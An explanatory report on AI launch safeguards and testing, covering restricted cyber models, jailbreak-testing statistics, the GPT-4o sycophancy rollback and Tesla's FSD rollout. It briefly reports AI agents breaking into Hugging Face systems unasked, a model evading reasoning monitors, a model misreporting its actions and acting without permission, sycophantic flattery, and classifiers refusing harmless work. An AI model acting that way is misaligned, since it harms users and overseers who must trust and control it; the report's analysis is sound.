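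On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge. Fable went on sale a week later. Anthropic had made its safeguards strong by making them less precise, so they also blocked a lot of harmless work.

The company published evidence for its change of mind. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. One testing partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

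By the rule of three, finding nothing in 1,000 hours is compatible with a true rate of one success every 333 hours, and a hundred equally skilled attackers would put in 333 hours in an afternoon. A technique for getting past the safeguards prompted the American export controls that took Fable offline days after its release. Anthropic restored it with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The earlier tests had given information about known tricks and casual attackers, but much less about what a determined person would invent.

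### Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for Astra's "critical" rating in cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of a user's computer when they opened a web page. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

The ordinary version of Astra can review code and fix flaws but refuses to write attacks. OpenAI first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue members later. It did not name a test result that would open access to the next group.

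In the company's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching a 90 percent chance would take 26 attempts, compared with five against GPT-5.6 Sol.

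Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account checks should stop some attackers before they make 26 attempts. But the test contains only jailbreaks that OpenAI thought of or had already seen. The announcement doesn't report how many requests the test included, how useful the 8.5 percent of answers would have been to a criminal, or how often Astra refuses legitimate work.

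Restricting who can use Astra also doesn't restrict Astra itself. An agent with its abilities could break into a system without being asked, as OpenAI's earlier agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI based a test on that incident, giving models a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning for unauthorised actions, but it found that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when told to try.

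### Biology, faces and voices

At first, Anthropic restricted biology even more heavily than cybersecurity. Fable 5 launched with almost every biology question blocked, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's tests had shown the model could give a malicious expert significant help. In August the company narrowed the restriction, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Fable could then explain a blood test or help a doctor, but it still refused work in virology, toxicology and the design of molecules.

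Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. Anthropic published how many fewer harmless questions the new version blocks, but not how many dangerous ones it misses, so outsiders have to trust the company about the risk.

OpenAI has gradually relaxed its limits on pictures of real people. In September 2022 it lifted DALL-E 2's ban on uploading photographs with realistic faces, saying that its filters had improved but giving no error rates. In March 2025 it allowed ChatGPT's new image generator to depict adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent specific harms instead of refusing whole subjects, which is a change of judgement more than a response to new evidence.

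OpenAI was more cautious with voice cloning. In March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and gave it to a few partners who had to get the speaker's consent. A year later it still hadn't made the tool generally available. OpenAI had said the decision would depend on small trials and public discussion, but it set no threshold for either. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That advice was useful whether or not OpenAI released the tool, because other companies were already selling voice cloning.

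### Adaptation buffers

The advice to banks is a small example of the argument for delay that Helen Toner makes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the world's best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A model with an ability that only one company has today may run on a laptop within a few years. Trying to keep that ability from criminals forever would therefore take more and more intrusive controls and still fail.

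Toner recommends treating the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the general availability of that ability as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what is coming and can prepare. Hospitals can improve their security, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Modest delays in spreading the ability and earlier forecasts of when it will arrive both lengthen the buffer.

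Others have made similar arguments. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* objects that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Toner admits the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. She also doubts adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of that problem.

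### How long is the buffer?

The natural way to measure how long a restriction matters is to see how soon open-weight models catch up, because their developers can't enforce restrictions on them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed models that perform about as well and compares their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's best model of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Open models from 2025 were six to ten months behind.

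Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. Epoch AI also found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. These numbers may be too low, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

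AISI warns that past lags don't predict how soon open models will reproduce a leap as large as Mythos Preview's. If it took four to seven months, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and early November 2026. The evidence on whether that happened is mixed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in August on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of writing attacks. On Epoch's broader measure, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six or seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had predicted in June that many companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months.

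Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the ongoing restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can only delay the release, since it can't restrict one capability to vetted users afterwards.

### Is it long enough?

A buffer of about six months is generous for an organisation that controls its own code and has people to fix it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to fix, and customers of Anthropic's security product fixed over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with a weaker public model. Mozilla, after its month of repairs, wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's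 makers know of it.)

At the pace of 2026, six months is plainly too short to fix the flaws in open-source software. In nearly five months, less than a tenth of the suspected flaws reached the maintainers. Having more people to check and fix flaws would help more than a longer delay. Anthropic has begun paying more attention to this, and works with a foundation that helps maintainers handle reports.

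Publishing a fix for a flaw also creates a danger, as with Chrome, because attackers can work backwards from the fix. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, which turned eight into working attacks by itself. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could do the same with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Withholding Mythos can't prevent this, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. The usual remedy is to install updates sooner, but that leaves less time for the staged rollouts that protect users from faulty updates.

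The restriction gave defenders more time in 2026, and some used it very well. But the people who most needed that time, such as volunteer maintainers and organisations that update slowly, got the least of it.

### Who pays for the delay?

Restrictions inevitably stop some legitimate work. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that average covers large differences between users. The classifiers would barely affect someone planning a holiday but would make the model almost unusable for a biologist. Most interventions also affect innocent people. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker and the classifiers stopped 5 percent of all sessions, at least 499 of every 500 stopped sessions would be harmless.

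Refusals especially hinder security workers, because their requests resemble an attacker's. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the leading models had frequently refused requests from many of these workers before OpenAI offered vetted users a more permissive model. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

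Anthropic replies that the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months. That argument holds up well for most users but less well for the biologist, who would have been waiting either way, though an answer from a weaker model is still better than a refusal. A company can also correct false refusals after release much more easily than it can undo an attack, so starting with strict rules makes sense as long as the company loosens them later. The August update is some evidence that Anthropic does.

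Access is also unequal. Claims Journal reported that about 200 organisations could use Mythos by June, while Anthropic believes that hundreds of thousands will need such tools. Anthropic, a private company, chose the 200 in consultation with the US government. OpenAI announced a billion dollars in credits for defenders such as water utilities and community banks, but the United States comes first. The best defence of limiting access is that a fix protects everybody who uses the software. Anthropic estimates that an attack on any one of most of its newer partners could affect more than 100 million people. A few well-chosen partners can therefore protect a large part of the world, but they can't protect a hospital whose old software comes from a firm outside the programme.

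Some defenders will prefer a model they control. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk nonprofit, considers this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he points out that criminals can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both can be right, because an open model helps a skilled security team immediately but does little for a hospital without such a team.

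Finally, restrictions can benefit the company that imposes them. Withholding Mythos brought publicity, as withholding GPT-2 had, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn credits Glasswing and Daybreak with a lot of good but is uneasy that the companies behind them later sold them as products. Fable's block on distillation protects the public from copies without safeguards, and it also protects Anthropic from competitors.

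A restriction can be useful even when the company has a commercial motive for it. The flaws that Mozilla fixed remain fixed, whatever Anthropic gained from the publicity. But the motive makes the company a poor judge of when to lift the restriction, because it may keep a profitable one too long or drop an expensive one too soon. Outsiders could judge better if companies published how often their safeguards block harmless requests and how often they miss harmful ones, and said in advance what result would change the decision.

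## What do millions of users find in the first days that testing missed?

Within days of a launch, AI companies often discover faults that their own tests missed. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it less than a week later because it flattered people. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Users noticed the flattery almost at once, but other harms linked to the same trait took months to recognise and more than a year to reach most of the courts now considering them.

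### What each test showed

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. The second and longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), goes through the checks one by one.

Before any user tries a new version, OpenAI runs it through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, programming and personality. The update generally did well on them, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. They did not cover ordinary users asking for an opinion on a business plan.

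OpenAI then ran A/B tests with a small group of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said one candidate version, which the company called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

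In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked with the model. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate people and had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion happened outside the formal test. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the fault before the launch and chose to go ahead.

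The update had good metrics, and the only evidence against it was the testers' impressions. The company launched it because users in the A/B tests had liked the model, and later said that decision was wrong.

### Five days in April

The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One day was hardly long enough for users to compare their impressions of how the chatbot behaved.

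Over the weekend, users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. It told one user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

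The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was one of "the last couple of" updates Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and programming. GG looked acceptable compared with HH, much as a bad release can pass a canary test if the previous release was just as bad.

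### Why the A/B test favoured the fault

An A/B test based on user approval can count the harm as a benefit. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a chatbot about a plan, and 300 of the plans are bad. An honest version gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent of users with good plans and 40 percent of users with bad ones, for a total of 680. A version that praises every plan gets 80 percent from both groups, for a total of 800. The 120 additional thumbs-ups all come from users with bad plans who were misled.

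Testing the two versions on a million users would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. A longer test might help if people whose plans fail come to trust the chatbot less, but some will blame bad luck, and others will keep returning for the praise. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

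The test was also a poor check because OpenAI had used the same kind of signal in training. During reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

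Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Testing changes one at a time, as engineers prefer to do with canaries, can miss a fault that appears only when several changes are combined. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but with the same incomplete set of measures.

It isn't clear that most users disliked HH, even after the full release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users hated it. The A/B test may have been right about what the average person enjoyed. The launch added written complaints, which described a problem that users couldn't express through ratings.

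### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an extra phase for volunteers to try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the rolled-back update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference. Some experts were astonished that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

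In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, the model had become worse in two ways: it didn't always give users an honest account of what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In 2025, the company had promised to block a launch for this kind of fault. Public worry about AI was also high that month, so the promise may not have been the only reason for the cancellation.

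### Nine launches compared

Similar episodes go back at least to 2016. The table shows the number of days from launch (for GPT-4o, from the end of the rollout) until complaints about the fault were widespread. Some figures are approximate.

| Launch | Who could use it | Days to discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, March 2016 | Anyone on Twitter | Less than 1 | Offline within two days |
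| Galactica, Meta's model for scientists, November 2022 | Anyone, through a demo | 1 to 2 | Demo withdrawn on the third day |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | People admitted from a waitlist | About 8 | Limit on the length of conversations after 10 days |
| Gemini's images of people, February 2024 | Gemini users in most countries | About 20 | Images of people paused for six months |
| Google's AI Overviews, May 2024 | Everyone in the United States | About 9 | More than a dozen fixes |
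| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 500 million weekly users | 2 | Rollback complete after 4 days |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, July 2025 | Anyone on X | Less than 1 | Faulty update reversed after 16 hours |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Anyone on X | About 7 | Limited to subscribers after about two weeks, then restricted further |
| Muse Image, Meta, July 2026 | Users of the Meta AI assistant | Up to 3 | Feature removed after 3 days |

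Five of the nine faults came to light within three days. But the list is biased towards faults found quickly, because a fault that nobody notices for two years doesn't become famous as a failed launch.

Microsoft's experience with millions of chatbot users did not prepare it for what happened when it released Tay on Twitter. Some 40 million people in China were using its chatbot XiaoIce, and it had stress-tested Tay and run user studies with varied groups, according to its *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). But a group of Twitter users worked together to make Tay post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for this one. It launched Tay on a Wednesday and was apologising by Friday, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

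The Bing chatbot is the best case for a limited preview. In long conversations, it produced threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft's waitlist limited how many people encountered this behaviour, and capping conversations at five exchanges largely stopped it. The preview worked because the first users were curious and willing to talk to the chatbot for two hours.

Gemini's fault came from an attempted improvement. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, much as OpenAI had done during the DALL-E 2 preview, but hadn't excluded requests for which a range made no sense. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got some who were Black or Asian. The fault took longer to attract attention than most of the others, perhaps because users saw it only when they requested particular historical scenes.

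A company that discovers a fault quickly may still be slow to correct it. In late 2025, people began using Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs without their consent. As with voice-cloning fraud, the people causing the harm were satisfied users. The pictures were public and complaints started within days, but xAI didn't block such edits of real people for all users until mid-January.

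Meta had less excuse in the Muse Image case, because the problem was in the design. The tool launched on 7 July, according to *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (The Straits Times, 2026). It let people use photographs from any public Instagram account as a reference for new images, unless the account's owner had opted out. Hollywood's main actors' union told members to change their settings, and Meta removed the feature three days after launch, conceding that it had "missed the mark" (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). Meta could have foreseen that people might object, so the launch mainly showed the company how many would and how loudly. A Google Earth AI feature lasted only a day that summer (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*).

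### How a crowd finds faults

Google tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, before releasing them to everyone in the United States. It hired people to attack the system, tried samples of typical searches and ran the feature on some real traffic. Nine days after the launch, reporters were writing about its advice to glue cheese to pizza (Morris, 2024, *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*).

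The first reason a crowd finds problems that such tests miss is that its requests are more varied. Another notorious summary answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked Google this before, so no sample of typical searches included it. Few serious web pages discuss the subject either. The summary relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, according to Google's *AI Overviews*.

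A model can also fail on ordinary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A developer who asks each question once could easily miss this unreliability, which shows up when many users ask similar questions repeatedly.

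At 97 percent accuracy, a million people who each asked one such question would get about 30,000 wrong answers. The error rate in everyday use should be lower, because the researchers built their test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. About 73 percent of the remaining errors involved reading images, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

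Many users also try to make a model fail. Companies pay testers to do this, but the public has more people, more time and stranger ideas. Tay's attackers succeeded in a day, and Google noticed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce bad summaries. These attempts can make a fault look more common than it is for ordinary users, but they are still useful because a determined attacker will eventually find the same weakness.

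Finally, a single screenshot can make a fault widely known. A company that relies on average ratings needs many unhappy users before the average moves, but one absurd answer can reach millions of readers overnight, and hundreds of them will try the same question. Some of these alarms are false. Google found a very large number of faked screenshots, including invented advice about smoking during pregnancy. It also reported that summaries broke its content rules in fewer than one in seven million different searches that showed one, or up to about 140 per billion. Google gave no figure for summaries that were wrong but broke no rules.

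People share only certain kinds of error. Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared posts about models' mistakes and kept only questions where a failure would be simple to explain, easy to relate to and shocking. These criteria suit a search for errors that go viral, but a harm that develops over weeks of private conversation meets none of them, and the person suffering it may not think anything is wrong.

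### Harms that the screenshots missed

OpenAI's staff had worried about emotional dependence long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the app Replika was using the company's technology to provide artificial friends, and many customers fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

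OpenAI first studied its users' attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024, almost two years after launch. With researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

Reports of delusions reached OpenAI in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI therefore already had a warning about where excessive validation could lead when it decided to release the HH update.

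The company couldn't tell how common such conversations were because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and material about child abuse, but not yet for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One accountant in New York had read in ChatGPT's answers that he was living in a simulated reality.

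In its first estimates, published in October 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 percent. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates came from a sample of conversations after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August, so they do not measure how common the signs were under GPT-4o. They also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. Some mental health professionals think the company is understating the risk, because perhaps 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking.

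OpenAI had enough users to investigate this much earlier. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.08 percent takes about 1.2 million users in each group, a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience. The A/B tests would have had to include more users and measure signs of distress as well as approval. They could then have shown how HH compared with GG, but not how either compared with a world without chatbots.

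Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The Bing chatbot had also gone wrong in long conversations in 2023. That led to a comic and alarming newspaper column, and a cap on the number of messages dealt with the problem. People who confide in ChatGPT for hours a day are much harder to protect this way, because they come for the long conversations.

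Users' dependence also makes rolling back a chatbot more harmful than rolling back a web server. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some people grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. By October 2025, Altman was promising to let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. That month the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Whether users returned daily was one of the measures that had favoured HH.

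### How the harms reached court

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April, two weeks before the release of HH, so the withdrawn update can't have played any part. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working on better support for people in crisis. It has denied responsibility for his death in court. By November 2025, it faced five wrongful-death suits.

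In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. By then, OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Suing under consumer protection law, they accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while it weakened safety for profit, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The suits also cover the company's hacking agents. No court has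 ruled on these claims yet. A state can generally win such a case by showing that a company deceived its customers, so even a victory might not show how often chatbots make people ill.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. In August 2026 it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide, but Common Sense Media reported in October that some of these protections did not work as intended. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate that version. So the courts may spend years examining models that OpenAI has already replaced.

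## What does Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta show about testing on the public?

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is software that Tesla sells to owners of its cars. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on ordinary streets, while the driver watches and takes over if it makes a mistake. Tesla began releasing it in stages in October 2020 as a "beta", or test version. The test put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as Tesla's customers.

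### From a few drivers to everyone who had paid

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent the beta to an undisclosed number of "expert, careful" drivers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, planned a wide release by the end of that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Regulator Vows to ‘Closely Monitor’ New Tesla Self-Driving Software* (2020). The wide release took 25 months to arrive, longer than OpenAI's waitlist for GPT-3 lasted.

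Most of the early testers worked for Tesla. In March 2021 the company told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the programme had 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees (Farkas, *Tesla discussions with DMV reveal interesting facts about FSD beta*). That October, Tesla let owners ask to join through a menu in their cars. It monitored applicants' driving and gave each a Safety Score out of 100, which fell if they braked hard, turned sharply or followed other cars too closely. Tesla admitted drivers with perfect scores first and then lowered the threshold. In November 2022 it dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought Full Self-Driving.

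| Date | Cars | Who could use FSD |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Undisclosed | Drivers chosen by Tesla |
| March 2021 | 824 | 753 employees and 71 others |
| October 2021 | 11,728 | The same groups, plus customers with the highest Safety Scores |
| January 2022 | 53,822 | More customers with high scores |
| September 2022 | About 160,000 | Customers with lower scores |
| February 2023 | 362,758 | Anyone who had bought the option |
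| October 2025 | About 2.9 million | Buyers and subscribers |

The September 2022 figure comes from the encyclopedia article *Tesla Autopilot*. The figures next to it and the later ones come from recall reports and a federal investigation. The October 2021 figure counts only cars running one version of the software. The last figure counts every Tesla in the US equipped with FSD, including those whose owners rarely or never use it.

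Tesla also released individual versions in stages. In November 2021, version 10.4 went to the company's quality team and then to employees. Tesla found a fault while employees had it, sent them a corrected version at three in the morning, and released that version to public testers later that day, according to Cristovao in *98 Safety Scorers to get Tesla FSD Beta 10.5 instead*. Drivers with a safety score of 98 were due to join with the next version.

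Choosing careful drivers was a sensible way to limit harm, since they were the most likely to correct the software in time. But it made the early results a poor guide to what average drivers would experience. In early 2022, Musk said FSD had not caused a single accident since its launch. The InsideEVs article *Musk* called this impressive if accurate, but gave much of the credit to testers being extra careful.

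The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, owned a Tesla with the FSD option and tried to qualify for the beta by earning a good Safety Score, but Tesla didn't admit the car. NHTSA asked for access in January 2022, and Musk publicly agreed that August, as InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* recounts.

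In spring 2024, Tesla replaced "Beta" in the software's name with "Supervised". The new name described the driver's job better but didn't mark a new stage of access, because every buyer in North America already had the software.

### Robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's taxi service began more cautiously. It started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Passengers needed an invitation. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without observers by August 2026.

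Tesla's Robotaxi fleet had driven 380,000 miles without an observer by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. That day, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into service in Austin. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over. Tesla told the regulator that it would add cars and places gradually. On 3 September, NHTSA also opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

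In October, NHTSA began considering a petition to investigate videos of Tesla's robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones. The agency estimated the fleet at 1,000 cars and listed no crashes related to the complaint (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

### A fault caught in a day

The beta's staged rollout worked best in October 2021. Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla released a new version to its testers. By Sunday morning, some had reported that their cars were giving false collision warnings or braking for no reason. When a car woke from a low-power mode, its two computer chips sometimes failed to communicate properly, which made the software misjudge how fast other vehicles were moving.

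Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, Tesla switched off automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) lists 11,728 affected cars and 39 related customer reports, with no known crashes or injuries.

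That is about one report for every 300 cars. At the same rate, the 824 cars of the previous March would have produced about three reports, so an even smaller first stage might have been enough. The fault was common, immediate and obvious, and Tesla could reverse it remotely.

### Faults that more than two years of stages missed

A staged rollout doesn't help if the company thinks a dangerous behaviour is desirable. From its first release, the beta had an optional setting that let the car roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla required certain conditions, including good visibility and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. It expanded the programme for 15 months with the setting in place. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, it agreed to disable the function in 53,822 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists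 no crashes or complaints related to rolling stops. The testers who chose the setting presumably liked it, as many ChatGPT users liked flattery.

In January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla about four more problems. FSD could enter some intersections on a yellow light that was about to turn red, stop for the wrong length of time at stop signs, respond badly to changes in the speed limit, and drive straight on from a turn-only lane. Michigan Public (2023) reported that NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests and considered them an unreasonable risk to safety. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) records that the company disagreed with the analysis but recalled 362,758 cars and corrected them with a software update. Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and no injuries.

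By then the public had been testing FSD for more than two years. Drivers had surely noticed their cars running yellow lights, but a driver who just corrects the car may never file a complaint. NHTSA's testers had a list of traffic laws to check the software against and no reason to overlook its mistakes.

Two later investigations concern crashes. NHTSA opened the first in October 2024, after four collisions in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla had begun switching from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and had added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine such crashes. In those it reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

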